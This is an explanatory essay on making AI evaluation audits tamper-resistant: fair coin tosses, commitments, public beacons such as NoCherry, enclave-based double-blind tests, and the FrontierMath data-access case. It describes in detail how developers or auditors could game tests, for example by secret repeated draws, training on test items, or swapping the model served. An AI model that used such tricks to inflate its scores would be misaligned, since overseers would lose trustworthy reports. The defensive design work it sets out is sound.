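Longer protocols can make the bias small. The parties could toss many coins by Blum's method and use the majority result. A party that stops early then spoils only one coin, which changes the majority with a probability of order 1/√r. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, reduce the bias to at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c. When r is large, this is about twice Cleve's minimum. In their protocol, a secret round decides the result. Messages before that round reveal nothing about the result and stopping after it is useless, so a cheat has to guess when it comes.

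A simpler solution is a contract that counts stopping as losing. Wu, Asharov and Shi point out in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss* that under this rule neither party can bias Blum's toss in its own favour. A party can still change the odds by losing on purpose, but it has no reason to. Blum proposed a similar remedy, in which the parties sign their messages and a judge can make a party who dislikes the result complete the toss.

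In an audit, the penalty for stopping has to be at least as bad as the worst result of the draw. A developer that stops should therefore fail the audit. Letting the auditor pick the part isn't a sufficient penalty, because an auditor that can't predict the scores can only pick at random, which gives the developer the second draw it wanted. If a hostile auditor stops, letting the developer pick the part is penalty enough. The deadline for revealing a digit can be generous, because a delay doesn't change a committed digit. A developer whose computer really failed can reveal its digit the next day.

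Other parties, such as a regulator or a group of customers, may also have a stake in the draw. Wu and colleagues show that if two players favour each result, each side can appoint one representative to make the toss, and no coalition of two players can improve its chances by cheating. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) extends this fairness to players who value many possible outcomes differently, as they might with ten parts with different scores.

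### Drawing without cryptography

Commitments rely on the assumption that certain calculations are too hard for a cheat. In 1991, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Nathan Linial studied how well two parties can draw at random if a cheat has unlimited computing power and sees every message.

The developer and auditor can't toss a single coin fairly by exchanging messages. Sanghvi and Vadhan (2008) note in *The Round Complexity of Two-Party Random Selection* that one party can always force the result. The exchange is a finite game with two possible results in which both players see every move, and in any such game one player has a strategy that always wins.

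A draw from many possible outcomes is safer. In Goldreich's (2003) summary of the main result, neither party can force the outcome into a set with a probability greater than √μ, where μ is the set's *density*, or its share of all the outcomes. In the full theorem, the limit is a constant times √μ. A cheat who favours 1% of the outcomes can therefore get one of them with a probability of up to roughly 10%.

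In the worked pool, just under 1% of possible 100-item evaluation sets would give the model a score of 75% or more. A cheating developer could raise its chance of such a score to roughly 10%. Fewer than one set in ten million would give the model 90% or more, so a cheating developer's chance of that score would be at most about three in 10,000. But if the draw is among ten parts and seven of them reach the pass mark, the limit is useless, because it allows a cheating developer an 84% chance of passing (√0.7) when an honest draw already gives it 70%.

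The protocol that Goldreich and his colleagues used resembles divide-and-choose. One party divides all the possible outcomes at random into two halves. The other picks a half at random, divides it at random and sends it back, and they continue until one outcome remains. If one party moves at random, the other can steer the result only to a limited extent. For this plain version, the researchers proved that the chance of landing in a set containing a fraction μ of the outcomes has a limit based on the fourth root of μ, or about 32% for a 1% set. A slightly different version lowers the limit to one based on the square root.

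The pool in the worked example has about 10¹⁴⁰ possible sets of 100 items, so the parties would need about 460 halvings to choose one. Sanghvi and Vadhan found a much shorter method. They number the outcomes and add them in a cycle that returns to zero after the last number. Each party sends a list of random outcomes, and the new candidates are all the sums of one outcome from each list. If either party is honest, a favoured set's share of the candidates is very unlikely to rise much. The parties repeat this step until few candidates remain, then finish by halving. The number of rounds barely grows with the number of outcomes.

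Sanghvi and Vadhan also describe a two-message protocol. One party picks K of N outcomes at random, and the other picks one of those K at random. Suppose N is 100 and K is 10. A cheating first party can always include its favourite outcome, which the honest second party then picks with probability 1/10. A cheating second party can pick its favourite whenever the honest first party includes it, which also has probability 1/10. Either party can therefore raise the chance of one outcome from 1% to 10%.

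A different K would protect one side better and the other worse. If ρ_A and ρ_B are the largest factors by which each side's opponent can multiply the probability of a single outcome, then every protocol of this kind satisfies

ρ_A × ρ_B ≥ N.

With 100 outcomes, at least one of the factors must be ten or more. So without cryptography, no protocol can keep both sides' chances of forcing a result below 10% for every set of outcomes that a fair draw would hit 1% of the time. In Blum's coin toss, a cheater who can't break the commitment can gain only by stopping the toss, which a contract can deal with. A developer and an auditor therefore have little reason to avoid commitments.

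### A draw that outsiders can check

A toss between a developer and an auditor can convince both that the pick was random, but not a regulator who suspects them of working together. The two could agree on their digits beforehand, and their signed messages would look the same as those from an honest toss. Drawing from a public source of randomness removes this possibility.

Karamuk and colleagues designed their protocol, NoCherry, for a benchmark owner who has to reveal a random sample of private items for inspection. The same kind of draw could select an evaluation set. It works in five steps:

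1. The owner computes a fingerprint of every item, mixing a secret random number into each. It signs the full list of fingerprints, together with the share of items to draw and the number of the beacon's current round.
2. The owner sends this list to several servers run by independent operators, and each server records when the list arrived.
3. Everyone waits for the beacon value that comes two rounds after the one named in the list. A server that receives the list too late must reject it.
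4. A fixed formula combines the beacon value with a fingerprint of the whole list and determines which items the owner must reveal.
5. Each server signs a receipt that records the list, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selection. The owner reveals the selected items, and anyone can repeat the calculation without contacting the servers.

The beacon is a service called drand, whose operators jointly issue a new value every three seconds. Each value is a digital signature that requires a minimum number of operators to produce. Each round has only one valid signature, so nobody can try several values and publish the one they prefer. Karamuk and colleagues rule out the random value built into the Ethereum blockchain, because the last participants in each cycle can bias it.

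The owner names the round so that all the servers use the same beacon value. Without this rule, a list could reach one server just before the beacon value changed and another just after, and the two would select different items. In tests with three servers and delays of up to three seconds, this happened in 211 of 420 trials. With the rule, the servers that accepted a list always selected the same items from it.

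NoCherry can draw a fixed number of items from the whole pool, like an ordinary random sample. Drawing one item from each of 100 groups would require the formula to produce a separate number for each group and the list to record each item's group.

The guarantee depends on standard cryptography being secure, fewer than the required number of beacon operators colluding, and at least one of the servers recording the arrival time honestly. A server colluding with the owner could accept a list after the beacon value was published and record an earlier time, and nobody could detect this from the receipt. An auditor should therefore decide in advance which servers it requires receipts from, since the owner can backdate a list only if all of them collude.

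The developer and the auditor could each run one of the required servers, so that each has one it trusts. But then either could again walk away after seeing the selection. A server can issue a receipt only after the beacon value is published, because the receipt includes the selection. A hostile auditor that dislikes the selection could withhold its receipt and claim that its server had failed. The contract should treat a missing receipt like an unfinished coin toss and penalise whoever runs the server.

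The protocol needs little computing time or storage. On a laptop, Karamuk and colleagues needed 0.2 seconds to commit to 100,000 items and 0.12 seconds to verify a receipt for a fixed-size draw. Checking 10,000 revealed items took another 0.3 seconds. The list takes about 67 bytes per item, or 67 kilobytes for the worked pool. They ran these tests on their own equipment and had not deployed the protocol in production when they published the paper.

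### Drawing again until the result is good

An owner can defeat an honest random draw by repeating it in secret. It could submit five lists of the same items, each in a different order or with different secret numbers. The formula would select a different sample for each list, and the owner could publish only the result it likes best. Naming the round doesn't prevent this, because all five lists can name the same round.

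Suppose ten of 1,000 items are faulty and the draw selects 100. A single draw misses all ten with probability 0.35. If P is the chance that one draw catches a fault, the chance that at least one of g draws misses them all is

1 − P^g.

With P = 0.65 and five draws, this is 0.88. If 50 items are faulty, the chance of escape rises from 0.45% to 2.2%. A developer could raise its score in the same way, as in the earlier example of ten private draws.

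Secret attempts also make penalties a weaker deterrent. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that when the auditor opens one item in ten, the penalty needed to deter an owner from planting one faulty item rises from nine times the gain with one attempt to 99,999 times with five.

One solution is for each server to register at most one list under each name. A name consists of the owner's signing key, a series title and a number within that series. If the auditor fixes the name and the required servers beforehand, and at least one of those servers follows the rule, only one list can collect receipts from all of them.

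The owner might still abandon a list after seeing which items the beacon selects. It could blame an unresponsive server and ask to start again under a new name. The auditor should therefore ask the servers directly which list they hold under the old name, instead of relying on receipts forwarded by the owner. If any server returns a list signed by the owner, the owner must complete that draw or fail the audit. The auditor should accept a new name only if every required server answers and none holds a list under the old one.

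This strict rule means that a genuine fault at one server can also fail the audit. In the tests with the more reliable way of naming the round, 14 of 140 lists did not get through to all three servers, always with artificial delays of 2.5 seconds or more. Drawing from a later beacon round would give the lists more time to arrive, and waiting an hour would be a minor delay for a single audit.

Limiting each name to one list doesn't help if the developer can invent new names. Anyone can generate more signing keys, so the auditor must know which key belongs to the developer and accept no other. Karamuk and colleagues plan a first deployment in which each institution joins by invitation and gets a single identity.

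### Dice, lotteries and beacons

Fixing a list and then drawing from it with public randomness is older than AI audits. In some election audits, officials first fix a list of where all the paper ballots are, then use a public random seed to draw a sample to check against the reported result. Dice are a traditional source for the seed, and Karamuk and colleagues note that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest has suggested using a beacon instead.

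RFC 3797 (2004) describes a similar method for choosing committee members at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The organisers publish the list of candidates and announce which public random values they will use before those values exist. As a further safeguard for audits, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs its own beacon, proposes that the party under audit publish a statement S. The seed for the sample is then a fingerprint of S combined with a later beacon value R. NoCherry uses the same construction and adds independent servers to prove that the list came first.

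*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, applies these ideas to the oversight of automated decisions, a problem closer to AI audits. It combines commitments with fair random choices and discusses the danger of repeated draws.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* proposes a reusable test set that also comes from a public draw, but a program fixed in advance generates the items. The lottery result determines which items the program produces. A lottery is a good source of randomness because anyone able to rig it could make more money by winning it than by skewing the evaluation.

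Several auditors can use the same items for different scoring rules, such as accuracy and harmlessness. Suppose there are k rules and every score should be within a margin e of its true value, except with probability δ. It is enough to generate

m = ln(2k/δ) / (2e²)

items. For one rule, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, this comes to 738 items. Twenty rules need 1,337, or less than twice as many. The scores describe only the kind of items that the program generates, and they can differ from the model's scores on real tasks by as much as the total variation distance between the two.

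The developer can also run these items itself and let each auditor check a few of the results. If the developer exaggerates its score by ten points, at least 10% of the results it reports must be false. An auditor that checks 29 results at random then has a 95% chance of finding a false one. If the two sides grade some answers differently, the method can reliably detect only exaggerations larger than twice their average disagreement.

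After the developer has committed to its answers, the auditor must make a new random choice of which results to check. If the lottery decided which results were checked, the developer would know them in advance and could report those truthfully while changing others.

### What the auditor still decides

With a public draw, the auditor no longer picks the items. Before the draw, the auditor and developer still have to agree on the pool, the size of the evaluation set, the scoring rules, the number of runs, which random value they will use and what happens if someone drops out. After the draw, the auditor should not be able to replace any item, because even a right to reject a few would let it favour one side.

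The auditor can also form the groups. It can safely use its predictions to do so, because the grouping cannot change the expected score if the groups are equal in size and the draw takes one random item from each. In the earlier example with 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, the auditor could form 50 groups of easy items and 50 of hard ones, which would reduce the standard error from 4.6 points to about 3.8. Even if its predictions were worthless, the standard error would be at most 4.8 points.

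## How are the chosen items kept secret, and the model kept fixed, until the test is over?

A fair draw is wasted if the developer can train its model on the chosen items before the test, or test one model and sell another. Doing the steps in the right order prevents much of this, but not all, because the developer has to read the items to split the pool well and normally receives the chosen items on its own servers when the auditor runs the test.

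### The order of steps

An audit that combines a split with a random draw should go through six steps:

1. The developer fixes the model and publishes a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
2. The auditor fixes the pool, the scoring program and the number of runs, and publishes a commitment to them.
3. One side splits the pool and publishes the split.
4. A random draw that neither side controls picks the evaluation set.
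5. The auditor runs the model on the chosen items straight away.
6. The auditor publishes the score, along with the items and records that the two sides agreed to release.

The table shows what a change in this order would allow in the worked pool, where the model passes 637 of 1,000 items.

| Change in the order | What it allows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees the pool before fixing the model | It trains on the whole pool | 100%, if it learns all 363 items that the model fails |
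| The developer sees the chosen items before fixing the model | It trains on those 100 items | 100%, if it learns about 36 items |
| The draw comes before the split | The developer fills the winning part with passes | 100% without any training |
| The auditor tests the model before fixing the pool | A hostile auditor keeps only items that the model fails | As low as 0% |
| The auditor fixes the scoring rules after the run | It chooses the strictest grading it can defend | Lower by the number of borderline answers |

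The first two steps can happen in either order, as long as each side commits before seeing what the other has fixed. If the model is already on sale, a hostile auditor can try out items on it before committing to a pool, so the developer should insist on a pool that the auditor committed to before the model's release.

The test should start soon after the items are drawn, because a developer that serves the model from its own computers could otherwise have staff answer the questions. The sample rules in Cruz and Aji allow 30 seconds per item. They suggest retrying an item at most once, and only after a temporary technical failure. If someone finds a bug in the scoring program, the organisers should disclose it, fix it and rerun every model. Otherwise a party could ask for repairs only where they help its own score.

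### Checking that the model stays the same

An auditor or neutral operator who runs the model can compare its weights with the published fingerprint. But most commercial developers only offer access over the internet. These developers can commit to a version number and a test period. Cruz and Aji point out that the auditor still can't tell whether the service passes some questions to another model or to undisclosed tools, and recommend reporting results from internet-only access separately, as weaker evidence.

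They also suggest repeating a few items during the test to see whether the answers change. A change doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model, because with the run-to-run variation measured for Qwen-Plus, about 11% of repeated items would switch between pass and fail even if the model stayed the same.

The developer could also release a different model after the audit. The auditor could draw another 100 items and run them on the released version, but scores on two honest draws typically differ by about 7 points, so this would reveal only a large drop. Repeating the original items gives a more precise comparison, but the developer may have trained on them by then.

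### What the developer learns by dividing

The developer has to see all 1,000 items to make the even split that protects both sides, because it needs to know which ones its model passes. This can't affect the current audit if the developer has already fixed the model. But the developer can train its next model on everything it saw, so scoring 100 items uses up the whole pool.

The auditor could show the developer only a fingerprint of each item. A fingerprint made with a secret random number contains no usable information about the item, so the developer could do no better than split the items at random. This keeps the items secret but loses the precision of an even split. The score then has the standard error of an ordinary random draw, or falls by about 7 points if a hostile, informed auditor picks the part.

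Short descriptions, such as "chemistry, hard", reveal a little more. They let the developer balance the subjects but also separate easy items from hard ones. In the earlier pool of 500 easy items (450 passes) and 500 hard ones (187 passes), the developer could make five parts of easy items and five of hard ones without reading any questions. A randomly picked part would then reach a 90% pass mark about 29% of the time, compared with 70% if the developer knew every result. Requiring 50 easy and 50 hard items in each part would reduce that chance to almost zero. The developer also has to trust the auditor's descriptions, though it can check them on a random sample of items that the auditor opens.

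Letting the auditor divide is simpler because the auditor already knows the items, and the developer doesn't need to see any of them before the run. With equal groups and a public draw, the auditor can't use the split to shift the expected score.

The remaining option is a pool so large that preparing for all of it amounts to learning the subject. If a developer learns a share f of the pool and would otherwise score P, its expected score rises by

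f × (1 − P).

If a model that scores 63.7% learns 5,000 of the items, its score rises by about 18 points when the pool has 10,000 items but by only 1.8 points when it has 100,000. A larger pool helps when the developer has seen only part of it. But a developer that divides the pool has seen all of it, and could train on all 100,000 questions if they are short.

Training on many questions doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the subject, either. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on new school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K than on the originals. A large pool of questions is a better defence when a program can generate new ones for every test, since there is no finished list to memorise.

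### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is an example of a developer having access to the pool. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a held-out set. Epoch AI was still finalising this set of 50 problems when it published the statement, and OpenAI would receive the questions in it but not the solutions.

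Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement until OpenAI gave permission, shortly before announcing its o3 model in December 2024. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material.

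At the time, nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the 25% score it reported for o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still developing the held-out set it needed to check the claim. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate.

A developer can keep a promise not to train on the items and still use them to shape its model. Several commenters on the post noted that a developer can run a benchmark on many small or unfinished models and keep the changes that raise the score. To rule this out, the developer would have to freeze its model before receiving the items.

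By 2026, OpenAI had exclusive access to all 290 problems in the benchmark's first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores were:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
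| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but the sets are small. With 53 held-out problems in the first three tiers, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so even a 15-point advantage could be hard to distinguish from chance.

The Tier 4 result is the opposite, with a higher score on the problems OpenAI could not see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 18% on the problems OpenAI could see and 50% on the others. The held-out problems may be easier for these models. This kind of comparison works best when the held-out items are drawn at random, because the two sets then differ in difficulty only by chance.

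Held-out problems don't stay fully secret after a test. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the questions passed through OpenAI's servers. Published work can also help a model solve a secret problem. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a shortcut in a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

The pool has also changed over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the use of different subsets, of 180 and 290 problems, as one possible reason why OpenAI's results differed from Epoch AI's. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which version they used.

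### Testing without showing the items

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the developer couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small models.

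In one of two evaluations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

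*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that brings the model and the prompts together in a *secure enclave*, trusted hardware, like that proposed in *TRUCE*, that encrypts everything in its memory. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers it contains, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the key. The enclave uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running.

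Before sending anything, each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. The sides can use a mock model and mock questions to check that their programs work together. They then upload the real material over encrypted connections and review each other's code. They may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets if an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The evaluation starts only when both sides approve, and they decide beforehand who receives the results.

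Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the software used in both projects, reported in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that an earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material.

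The evaluators still had to trust several companies, and Google in particular. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip's manufacturer and the cloud operator don't work together against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud operator and the developer under test, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but couldn't rebuild it to check that the enclave ran exactly that code. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much work, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything, which AVERI knew and accepted.

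Google had to trust the chips to protect its weights. It also had to trust AVERI with the grading, because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would make the evaluators less dependent on Google, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. A host that learned the score first could stop the test before the other side saw the result, so the contract should treat a shutdown like an unfinished coin toss and penalise the host.

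An enclave works well when the auditor groups the items and a public draw chooses among them. The auditor commits to the pool and forms the groups, the draw picks the items, and the model answers them in the enclave. A program in the enclave could also check the model's weights against the developer's published fingerprint. The enclave couldn't show that customers get the same model, or that the items are sound. To check the items, the auditor would still have to open a random sample of the ones not drawn for inspection.

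The enclave could run the model on the entire pool and split the pool evenly without showing anyone the items. But the audit could then report the score on all 1,000 items, so it would not need a split.

### Hiding which answers count

Another approach is to show the developer the whole pool but hide which items count. Godinot and colleagues do this with *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The developer first commits to its answers to every question, so it can't change them during the lookups. Each lookup took less than four seconds, even in the largest database they tested.

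When the audit set is hidden, a provider can't falsify only the answers that count. The auditor detects cheating by including questions whose true answers it already knows, for example because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. In one experiment with 50 such questions, hiding the audit set raised the estimated chance of detection from 68% to 90%. In another, where one of the groups being compared made up only 8% of the data, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

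Detection improves because the provider can't be sure which items the auditor will draw, so it has to falsify a larger share of its answers to be safe. The improvement is smaller than you would expect from the number of extra false answers. A provider may have to falsify four times as many, but they are spread over a larger set.

When this method is used for an AI test, the developer sees every item, and somebody has to pay to run the model on the whole pool. The method is therefore better suited to questions that don't need to stay secret and systems that are cheap to run.

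### How often a pool can be used

Repeated tests expose the pool to the developer even if the developer never divides it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students forget most of the questions and can't easily spread them, while a model's developer receives the full text of every question and may store it. Some testers require developers to delete the questions but usually can't check whether they have.

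Suppose an auditor draws 100 items from the full pool of 1,000 for each audit, and the developer keeps every item it sees and trains the next model to pass it. If the model would otherwise still score 63.7%, the expected score rises as follows:

| Audit | Share of the pool seen before | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 63.7% |
| 2nd | 10% | 67.3% |
| 3rd | 19% | 70.6% |
| 6th | 41% | 78.6% |
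| 11th | 65% | 87.3% |

By the third audit, the gain is larger than the standard error of a single draw. The auditor can prevent this gain by retiring each item after use, but the pool is then empty after ten audits. If the developer divides the pool, one audit uses it up, so ten audits would require 10,000 items. A commenter on the LessWrong post quoted job advertisements in which Epoch AI offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 10,000 items would cost $3 million to $10 million.

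First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, uses each one only once. For its October 2026 test, five systems worked on ten problems over four days, with 24 hours each and no human input. The organisers published all the problems, solutions and referee reports within two weeks, and planned the next test for January 2027.

Testing every system at the same time prevents any of them from benefiting from another's test. But ten problems give an imprecise score. The best system solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but a score of seven out of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

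Even single-use items may have been exposed before the test. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the organisers of an earlier round tried about 20 candidate problems on leading models to see whether the models could already solve them, using a service that promised not to retain the data. An auditor could instead screen items with models that run on its own computers.

### Public or private items

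Publishing the items lets outsiders find errors in them. Cruz and Aji report that Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of mistakes on the original GSM8K, and that Llama made eight times as many as Claude once researchers had corrected the benchmark's errors. But published items soon stop measuring ability. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

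One proposal is to keep the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT comes close, since its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outsiders still have to trust the owner not to favour a paying client. Cruz and Aji prefer to keep the items secret only until the test is over and then release everything.

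An auditor can combine the two approaches by publishing the 100 items it has just used and keeping the other 900 sealed. Anyone can then check the published items against the commitment and look for faults. If the developer received those items on its own servers, they are no longer safe for testing its later models, so the auditor loses little by publishing them unless it wanted to use them on other developers. If the test took place in an enclave, the items are still secret, and publishing them prevents the auditor from using them again.
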